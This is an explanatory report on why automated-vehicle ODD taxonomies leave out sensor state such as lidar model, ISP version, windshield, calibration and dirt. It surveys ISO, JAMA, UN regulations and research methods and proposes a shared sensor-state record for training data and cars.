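Suppose a carmaker replaces a 64-beam lidar with a 32-beam one in a system designed for sunny motorways. Under ISO 34503, its ODD description might contain these four statements:

- road type = motorway
- rainfall = 0
- light = full daylight
- speed ≤ 130 km/h

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives such statements an exact meaning. Each attribute A has a value I(A) that depends on the time t and the place (x, y), and a statement compares this value with a permitted one, d. For the first statement, the comparison is

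I(road type)(t, x, y) = motorway

The car is inside its ODD if all the statements are true. None of them refers to the lidar, so at the same speed on the same stretch of motorway they are true with either lidar, even if perception is considerably worse with one of them. In the Bosch recordings, a similar change of lidar lowered an unchanged detector's score by a fifth.

Leaving sensors out of the ODD also affects how test coverage is measured. ISO requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it they cover. Suppose the ODD contains three road layouts, four traffic densities and three levels of daylight, which makes 36 combinations, and the carmaker has tested all of them with the old lidar. Coverage is 100%, and it stays there when the carmaker switches to a new lidar that nobody has tested. If the lidar model were an attribute with two values, there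 would be 72 combinations and coverage would drop to 50%.

Training data have the same problem. ASAM's concept paper suggests judging whether a collection of recordings is complete by comparing it with the ODD. A collection recorded entirely with the old lidar could pass this check.

Recording sensor properties also multiplies the combinations to test. Ten properties with two values each would turn the 36 combinations into 36 × 2¹⁰, or about 37,000. Many sensor properties hardly affect performance in most scenes, so testers could skip most of these combinations, but they would need evidence to decide which ones.

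### How a sensor change becomes a limit on the scene

A careful carmaker would check whether the new lidar still suits the old ODD, and narrow the ODD if necessary. Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri (2024), in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, show how this could work. They start from UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, under which a car driving at 130 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 150 m ahead. They then measured the greatest detection range of two sensor sets in the CARLA simulator:

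| Sensors | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 204.8 m | 135.0 m |
| Camera and lidar | 204.8 m | 193.4 m |

At night, the camera alone falls 15 m short of the required range, so the researchers add a rule that forbids the car to drive at night. The finished description would contain this rule but not the reason for it, which is the missing lidar. The regulation sets a different range for each speed, so a lower speed limit at night might also have worked. The figures come from a simulated village scene and illustrate the method rather than measure real sensors.

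With this method, a sensor change affects the description only if it crosses a limit. Suppose the 64-beam lidar detects cars at 220 m and its 32-beam replacement at 170 m. Both exceed the required 150 m, so the ODD stays the same, but the margin shrinks from 70 m to 20 m. If dirt then shortens each range by 15%, the old lidar still reaches 187 m, while the new one reaches only about 145 m and falls short. A detector could also miss more pedestrians at 50 m while its maximum range stays the same.

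### Comparing vehicles with different sensors

Operating-domain taxonomies leave sensors out partly because cities and regulators need to compare vehicles of different designs. ISO gives the example of a city council that writes an ODD into its requirements for an automated transport service. The council may want a shuttle that runs in moderate rain, whatever combination of cameras, lidar and radar it uses.

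A rule about beam count could exclude a good design. For example, a council that required at least 64 beams would reject the 40-beam lidar in Fang and colleagues' simulations, although it was nearly interchangeable with the 64-beam one.

This is a strong argument against prescribing sensors, but it gives little reason not to record them. Registration papers record a car's engine without requiring a particular type. A regulator could likewise list each shuttle's sensors and still compare shuttles by the weather they can handle.

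AVSC states that outsiders can't determine a system's complete ODD through their own tests, so manufacturers have to describe it in enough detail for regulators and road operators. If a manufacturer changes the lidar but keeps the old description, a regulator who has only that description has no reason to ask for new tests.

### Whether the ODD covers only the outside world

The operational design domain (ODD) excludes sensors if the term covers only conditions outside the car. Delegates argued over this definition in FRAV, a United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) working group on automated vehicles. Law Insider, a legal reference site, includes notes from the debate in its entry *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition*. In document FRAV-39-13, China proposed a footnote that limited the ODD to the vehicle's external environment. A different term could then cover all conditions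 together.

The United Kingdom objected that the ODD includes a maximum speed, which isn't external. The Netherlands agreed, and pointed out that the ODD of automated lane-keeping systems restricts them to a single lane. SAE sided with China and distinguished conditions from capabilities. In its example, a system's own limit of 60 km/h is an internal constraint, whereas its use on roads with speeds up to 120 km/h is an ODD condition. The United Kingdom doubted that the group had agreed on this distinction, and France feared that the footnote would cause confusion. The delegates accepted the footnote in brackets, which usually mark unsettled text in such drafts.

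The notes contain no argument about sensors. If the group had followed the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, the ODD would have included the car's speed and choice of lane, but not necessarily its lidar.

Conditions are also hard to separate from capabilities. Shakeri defines the operational domain as the car's physical surroundings, but one of his example statements limits the car's speed. DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), a working document from the French government's transport directorate, treats speed as a capability. It expresses a similar reservation about counting connected signals as conditions, because the ability to receive them belongs to the system. ISO 34503 nevertheless lists connectivity among the environmental conditions.

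The definition of the ODD doesn't fully explain why sensors are missing, since the taxonomies already make exceptions for speed and connectivity. China's wider term, "operational design conditions", also shows that developers can limit the ODD to external conditions and still record the vehicle's status beside it. *GB/T 44721-2024* (2024) requires a detection range that suits the operational design conditions. A developer who fits a new lidar therefore has to check this range again, even if the description doesn't name the lidar.

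### Industrial secrecy

DGITM considers detection and recognition capabilities to be probably the most sensitive trade secrets, so companies may not want to publish them. A common list of attributes also becomes difficult to write if every company defines its ODD by what its own system can detect. DGITM therefore concentrates on roads, visibility and traffic conditions.

Detection performance is more sensitive information than the number of sensors. Waymo has published how many cameras, lidars and radars its cars carry, and anyone can see a lidar on a roof. A company would have more reason to keep secret the distance at which its car recognises a child in fog, or the size of object it can detect. One of DGITM's illustrations includes a figure of the second kind, for a system that detects objects larger than 100 cm on its own and larger than 10 cm with outside supervision. Such a figure would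 also help a regulator more than the number of lidar beams would.

Secrecy can justify restricting access to sensor details, but it doesn't justify leaving them unrecorded. Tesla, for example, asked NHTSA to keep its camera details confidential. China has since announced mandatory standards that replace *GB/T 44721-2024*, and Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* reports that carmakers must submit the system's architecture and operating principles before they launch a new model. A public ODD description could give only a version number for the sensing chain, while the regulator holds the details. Readers could then tell that the sensors had changed without learning how well they perform.

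### Dirt as a fault

The taxonomies may also omit a dirty lens because engineers regard it as a fault, which they handle separately from operating conditions. The self-monitoring rule in PAS 1883 fits this explanation, since it requires the system to monitor its own state and stop the car safely if necessary.

This approach suits a lens covered in mud or a laser that stops firing. It doesn't suit the 32-beam lidar, which works exactly as its maker intended. A new tone curve isn't a fault, and neither is a replacement windshield that passes inspection. Software that looks for broken parts would have no reason to raise an alarm in any of these cases, although the perception model might perform worse in all of them. (ISO 21448, a separate safety standard, covers hazards in systems without faults.)

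DGITM suggests a separate ODD for each degraded version of a system. For example, a car with a partly blocked front camera might still be allowed on motorways by day but not at night. The permitted conditions could change during a drive as the sensors get worse.

Dirt builds up gradually, so developers have to decide where A ends and A′ begins. If a car has four cameras and developers distinguish three levels of soiling for each, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible states, which they would have to group. DGITM proposes setting the boundary at the level of degradation where the system can no longer recognise safety signs. This is more useful than a fixed percentage of dirty pixels, because a small stain in the wrong place can hide a sign. But the car has to notice that it can't recognise a sign, which is difficult when it doesn't know the sign is there.

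### One ODD for each sensor set

Shakeri argues directly against treating the ODD as independent of the sensors. In his words, it "alters with every alteration in sensor setup or system design decision". He separates the *operational domain* (OD), the surroundings in which vehicles drive, from the ODD, the part of those surroundings in which a particular system can operate safely. For systems with 64-beam and 32-beam lidars,

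ODD₆₄ ⊂ OD and ODD₃₂ ⊂ OD

and the two subsets may differ. What ISO calls an ODD taxonomy is then really a taxonomy of the operational domain. This makes it reasonable to leave sensors off the list, because a wet motorway is equally wet for every car. But it also means that an ODD description is incomplete unless it identifies the system it belongs to, including its sensors. DGITM's pairing of each ODD with one system leads to the same requirement.

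A change of sensors can alter the ODD but does not always do so, so someone has to check. In a simulation by Shakeri, Eichenseer and Sarkar, adding a lidar left the daytime detection range at 204.8 m, so the daytime limits did not need to change. A manufacturer may also have chosen a narrower ODD than its sensors would allow, which leaves room for a somewhat weaker replacement.

ASAM's concept paper starts from nearly the opposite position, that an ODD definition must remain valid for the vehicle's whole life. Replacement parts, software updates and ageing make this difficult. It's possible only if the original ODD allows for the worst state that the sensors will reach. If a lidar keeps 80% of its range after years of wear and must still detect objects at 150 m, its range when new has to be at least

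150 / 0.8 = 187.5 m

The same paper mentions measuring how an ODD tightens or expands over time, so ASAM probably didn't mean that its limits could never change.

AVSC's procedure includes a step for revising the description after a change to the route or operation, such as long-term roadworks. A new lidar does not change the route, and it does not obviously change the operation. But AVSC also describes the ODD as part of the product's design, so treating a sensor change as another reason for revision would be consistent with that view.

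Sensors also limit which conditions a description can contain. The Chinese standard requires the car to be able to identify every listed condition continuously, and pothole size is one of its elements. If a developer permits only roads with potholes less than 5 cm deep, then replaces a lidar that can measure this depth with one that can't, the limit no longer meets the requirement, although neither the limit nor the road has changed. DGITM and AVSC would allow the information to come from outside the car, for example from a fleet's control centre. Otherwise, the developer would have to either add a sensor that can measure the potholes or remove the limit and show that the car can handle deeper ones.

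## Safety methods that do record the state of the sensors

An ODD description is one part of the safety documentation for an automated car. Other safety methods list dirty lenses, misaligned cameras and worn lidars as possible causes of accidents, and some use the state of the sensors to decide where a car may drive. Most identify ways a sensor can depart from its normal state, so they handle mud on a lens better than a new lidar that works as intended.

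### Sensors in scenario-based testing

ISO 34502 describes how to use selected scenarios to test automated driving on limited-access highways. According to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the standard applies to product development, so it doesn't cover a windshield that a workshop replaces years later.

The approach behind the standard comes from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA). Its *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) sorts the causes of perception errors into three groups: the car and its sensors, the surroundings, and the object to be recognised. The first group includes the car's load and suspension, how each sensor is installed and calibrated, and anything on a sensor's front surface.

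For each type of sensor, JAMA arranges the causes in a matrix. Each row is a cause, such as mud, and each column is a physical effect, such as a weaker signal. The cells rate the effect as small, medium or great. These are the highest ratings for some of the causes:

| Cause | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Mud or dust on the front surface | Great | Great |
| Water on the front surface | Great | Great |
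| Sensor points in the wrong direction | Great | Small within the adjustment range, medium outside it |
| Ageing of the lens or lidar surface | Small | Great |

The camera matrix includes new tyres, because they change the camera's height. It lists variation between windshields as a small effect, which is more accurate for ordinary cameras than for the telephoto cameras that Wolf and colleagues studied. Neither matrix has a row for a new ISP version or a different beam pattern, though the lidar matrix has a column for points with an unexpected distribution, which a new beam pattern could produce.

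To test a cause, engineers have to decide how severe to make it. JAMA takes its severity ranges from laws and environmental statistics. For example, authorities close roads when visibility drops below 50 metres, so 50 metres can be the limit for a fog test. JAMA gives no such range for dirt on a lens or an error in a camera's direction. It is stricter about tyres. Nobody may operate the car knowing that its tyres are extremely worn, and the car has to detect a slow puncture before the wheel rim touches the road.

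A car passes if it avoids collisions at least as well as a competent and careful driver during the disturbance. JAMA judges the whole system after the car has combined the data from all its sensors, so a car with a muddy camera can pass if its lidar and radar compensate.

This protection is weaker if one cause degrades several sensors at once. In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, Zendel (2023) found that many camera hazards, such as transparent and reflective surfaces, also degrade lidar data. Road spray could also cover both sensors. A test that dirties only the camera may therefore overestimate how much the lidar helps.

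### A checklist for image data

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), first used in the chemical industry, is a systematic search for things that can go wrong. Engineers list the properties of a system, combine each one with guide words such as "more", "less" and "other than", and ask what each combination could mean. VDA's *TRS Yellow Volume* (2025), a German car industry handbook, includes HAZOP among its analysis methods.

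In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision. They followed the flow of information from light sources, through the air and the objects in a scene, to the camera (the "observer") and the algorithm. They divided the camera into optomechanics and electronics. The whole model has 52 properties, and pairing each with 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. Some combinations had several meanings and others had none, and the final list contains 947 entries.

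One entry combines exposure with the guide word "less". The camera exposes for a shorter time than expected, so the sensor captures less light and the algorithm can't match details in the dark image. Another entry combines the aperture with "as well as". Reflections between the lenses project the aperture's outline into the image, and the algorithm may mistake it for an object.

The team used the list to check three datasets for stereo vision, which calculates distances from two camera images. Experts judged 289 entries relevant to this task. KITTI contained examples of 76 of them, or 26%, and the other two datasets contained examples of 57 and 34. Many sensor effects were missing from all three. Comparing a dataset with an ODD doesn't check for such gaps, because the dataset can include every road type and still contain no underexposed images.

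The team also tested whether the hazards affected six algorithms. In the image areas that experts had marked as hazardous, error rates were between 1.05 and 2.23 times those for the whole images. The evidence from KITTI is weaker because KITTI's reference distances covered only 37% of the pixels in the marked areas.

The list has two limits as a record of sensor state. "Less exposure than expected" means little without a record of the expected exposure, which changes with a new camera. The entries also give no amounts, so they can show that a dataset contains blur but not whether it contains as much blur as a particular windshield causes. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (2022), from the University of York, goes further by using the results of a guide-word analysis to inform the design and verification of a perception system.

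### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards in systems without faults, uses *triggering condition* to mean a specific condition that makes such a system react hazardously. For example, a low sun might cause a working camera to miss a pale lorry.

The standard can also cover the healthy 32-beam lidar, which has no row in JAMA's matrix. The lidar's limitation is that it returns few points from distant objects, and the triggering condition could be a pedestrian far ahead. But the analysis applies only to that lidar, so engineers need to record which lidar they analysed and repeat the analysis if the carmaker changes it.

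A misaligned camera is harder to classify. A broken bracket is a fault, so it falls under ISO 26262, which covers functional safety. A camera that is slightly misaligned but within its mounting tolerance has no fault, so it falls under ISO 21448. If different teams handle the two standards, each could assume the other has dealt with a half-degree error.

*Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems* describes how to test the consequences of sensor limitations by injecting perception errors. It distinguishes general errors, which don't depend on the type of sensor, from errors specific to one sensor technology. Such a test can show what happens if a car stops detecting a pedestrian for half a second, but how often a dirty lens causes this still has to be measured separately.

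Injecting errors is also harder with end-to-end driving models, which may not produce a list of objects that a tester could alter. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a University of Waterloo thesis, argues that existing assessments do not capture how degraded perception affects these models' decisions.

Czarnecki and Salay (2018) start from uncertainty instead of individual hazards. They list seven factors that contribute to uncertainty in a trained perception model, including gaps in the recorded situations, labeling errors, sensor properties, and differences between development and operation. A new windshield can involve the last two, since it may blur the image and also make it unlike the training data. The list helps engineers find such problems but doesn't specify how large a difference is acceptable.

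ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers the whole life of an AI system, including dataset requirements and monitoring after release. A developer could use the dataset requirements to state which cameras and ISP versions the training data must contain, then check them again when the ISP changes. If the developer includes the sensing chain, these requirements would connect the data to the car more directly than a list of hazards does.

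### Narrowing the ODD while driving

Some methods use the state of the sensors to change the ODD. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell (2018) proposes that a car store a version of its ODD and adjust it to what the system can currently do. After a failure, the car could continue under tighter limits instead of always stopping. Colwell built a proof of concept for the University of Waterloo's research vehicle. Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018) presented the idea at a conference in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*.

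One way to write the rule is

permitted conditions at time t = all c in the ODD for which P(c, k(t)) ≥ P_min(c)

Here c is a combination of conditions, such as night and a speed of 130 km/h, and k(t) is the state of the sensing chain at time t. P is the system's performance, for example its detection range, and P_min is the performance it needs.

The method from SETLabs and the German Aerospace Center (DLR), described in the previous section, makes a similar comparison during development. Eichenseer and colleagues use regulations to determine which manoeuvres a car must perform, then determine the range, accuracy, sensitivity and response time its sensors need for them. If the sensors fall short, the developer either improves them or narrows the ODD.

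Their simulated ranges can also illustrate a restriction during a drive. If the lidar fails at night, the camera's 135 m falls short of the 150 m required at 130 km/h, so the car has to leave its ODD or slow down. Suppose it needs half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². The highest speed v at which it can stop within 135 m follows from

v² / (2 × 5) + 0.5v = 135

which gives 34.3 m/s, or about 124 km/h. The car could therefore continue at 120 km/h if the rest of the system still worked. If dirt on the camera then reduced the range to 80 m, the limit would fall to about 93 km/h.

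The accuracy of the calculation depends on how well the car detects the state of its own sensors, and the car can miss a thin film of dirt or a tilted roof rack. The developer also has to measure P in advance for each sensor state, using the perception model that is in the car. A new tone curve would probably not activate the restriction, since no part of the system reports a failure.

### What UN rules require after a change

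Carmakers in many countries need approval under United Nations (UN) regulations before they can sell a type of car. UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates, requires carmakers to have a system for managing updates, to record the software versions relevant to the approval, and to identify the vehicles that will receive each update. Before releasing an update, they must assess whether it affects an approved system or the safe operation of the car.

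A new ISP version should therefore produce records, including the kind of version data that NHTSA requested from Tesla. But the regulation doesn't prescribe a perception test, so the carmaker has to recognise that a change in image processing could affect detection. The regulation's procedure covers only software updates, so it doesn't apply to a new windshield or a bent bracket.

UN Regulation No. 157, which applies only to automated lane-keeping systems, sets minimum detection ranges and requires the system to respond when environmental conditions shorten its range, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. It also directly addresses the state of the sensors by requiring manufacturers to provide evidence that wear and ageing won't reduce sensing performance below the minimum during the vehicle's life.

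On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted a broader rule, the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rule is now UN Regulation No. 185, and under the procedure in the United Nations' *CN.288.2026* (2026), it takes effect for every member country that doesn't object or opt out. The forum also developed a matching global technical regulation, No. 26, for use under a separate agreement.

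The new rules rely less on fixed tests than on a *safety case* (a documented argument that the system is safe), management processes and in-service monitoring, as Japan's representative explained in a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The law firm Sidley (2026) notes that the draft global technical regulation set no quantitative performance requirements and mandated no specific technology. A carmaker could include a record of sensor state in its safety case, but carmakers and authorities would have to decide how large a change requires new tests.

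Regulators are still working on the details of the new rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a Chinese proposal from February 2026 to cover sensor failures in the guidance document, which explains the requirements without adding obligations. A May 2026 list of further work, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes "system updates and thresholds". In the United States, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance in July 2026.

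### A record for the training data and the car

The methods above record different parts of the sensing chain, and most of the information stays in separate documents. A more useful record would use the same fields for the training data and for each car, so that software could compare them. The example below is hypothetical, and its limits are only illustrations:

| Field | Training data | Car today | Difference that triggers a check |
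|---|---|---|---|
| Lens and windshield | Lens A, windshields from two suppliers | Lens A, windshield from a third supplier | Any new type of part |
| ISP version | 4.1 | 4.3 | Any change in processing |
| Lidar scan pattern | List of 64 vertical angles | Same list | Any line more than 0.1° from the nearest trained line |
| Calibration | Error up to 0.1° | Last calibrated 14 months ago, estimated error 0.3° | Error above 0.24° |
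| Soiling score (share of image covered) | 0 to 0.10 | 0.04 | Score above 0.10 |

The calibration limit comes from deciding that the car may misplace an object 60 m away by at most 25 cm sideways:

arctan(0.25 / 60) ≈ 0.24°

The lidar entry lists the beam angles, not just the beam count, which was a poor predictor of the results in Fang and colleagues' simulations. A record containing only "64 beams" would not show that a new lidar had the same number of beams at different angles.

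In this example, three of the five fields need attention:

- The new windshield may blur the image. A workshop should measure the sharpness of the camera and the glass together. If the result lies outside the range in the training data, engineers should test the detector on images taken through that type of windshield.
- For the new ISP, engineers can process stored raw images with both versions and run the unchanged detector on the results. They should compare average precision and also how many distant pedestrians exceed the planner's confidence threshold.
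- The calibration error calls for recalibration. A retest is necessary only if the error remains or if the carmaker wants to permit larger errors.

The soiling score is within its limit. If it rose above 0.10, the car would wash the lens and, if that failed, narrow its ODD. A new ISP version affects every car that receives it, so one test can cover the whole fleet, whereas the windshield and calibration checks apply to individual cars.

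Each recording in the training data needs its own record of sensor state, because a summary of the whole dataset can hide unusual combinations, such as all the snow scenes coming from an older camera. With separate records, a developer can count the combinations and find such a gap before training.

If the unchanged detector passes the test with ISP version 4.3, engineers can add that version to a list of tested versions. They shouldn't add it to the training record, because the detector wasn't trained on images from that version. Someone investigating a later crash could then tell which versions the detector was trained on and which it was only tested with.

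### Cost, secrecy and thresholds

Such a record takes little storage space. Saving 100 bytes of ISP settings for every frame from eight cameras, each running at 30 frames per second, takes about 86 megabytes an hour. Most other fields rarely change, so the car can store them once per drive.

Testing is the larger burden. JAMA cites an estimate that demonstrating that automated driving is safe with 95% confidence takes about 11 billion miles, and notes that a modified system would need similar testing again. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 50 years to cover that distance. No carmaker could do that for every ISP update, so checks must be narrower. Replaying stored images is much faster, but it tests only perception and can't show how other road users would have reacted to the car.

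Strict triggers could also do harm. If every small change required weeks of testing, a carmaker might delay an update that helps the car detect pedestrians at night. Running a short replay for every update, and longer tests only if the results change, would reduce this risk.

Secrecy is also a problem between companies. A supplier may sell a camera without telling the carmaker exactly how its ISP works. The supplier could instead provide a *hash*, a short code calculated from the ISP's settings that in practice changes whenever they do. The carmaker would then know that the processing had changed, but not how. Because the hash doesn't show how large the change was, the carmaker would have to run the replay even after a harmless one.

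The lack of agreed thresholds is harder to solve. JAMA rates effects in words, and the UN working group still lists thresholds as future work. A single limit for all cars may also be too strict or too loose for a given detector, because the same misalignment harmed some detectors far more than others in the calibration experiments.

A regulator could instead limit the loss of performance, for example by allowing pedestrian recall at 50 m to fall by no more than one percentage point. Each carmaker would then work out how much blur or misalignment its own detector tolerates. This would keep the rule independent of the technology, but it requires large tests. If a detector finds 90% of pedestrians, the standard error of recall in a test with n independent examples is

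√(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

With 1,000 pedestrians this is 0.95 percentage points, which is too large to detect a one-point loss reliably. With 10,000 it is 0.3 points. Comparing both ISP versions on the same raw images usually requires fewer pedestrians, because most are equally easy or difficult to detect in both versions. To test a new windshield or lidar, the carmaker would first have to make new recordings.
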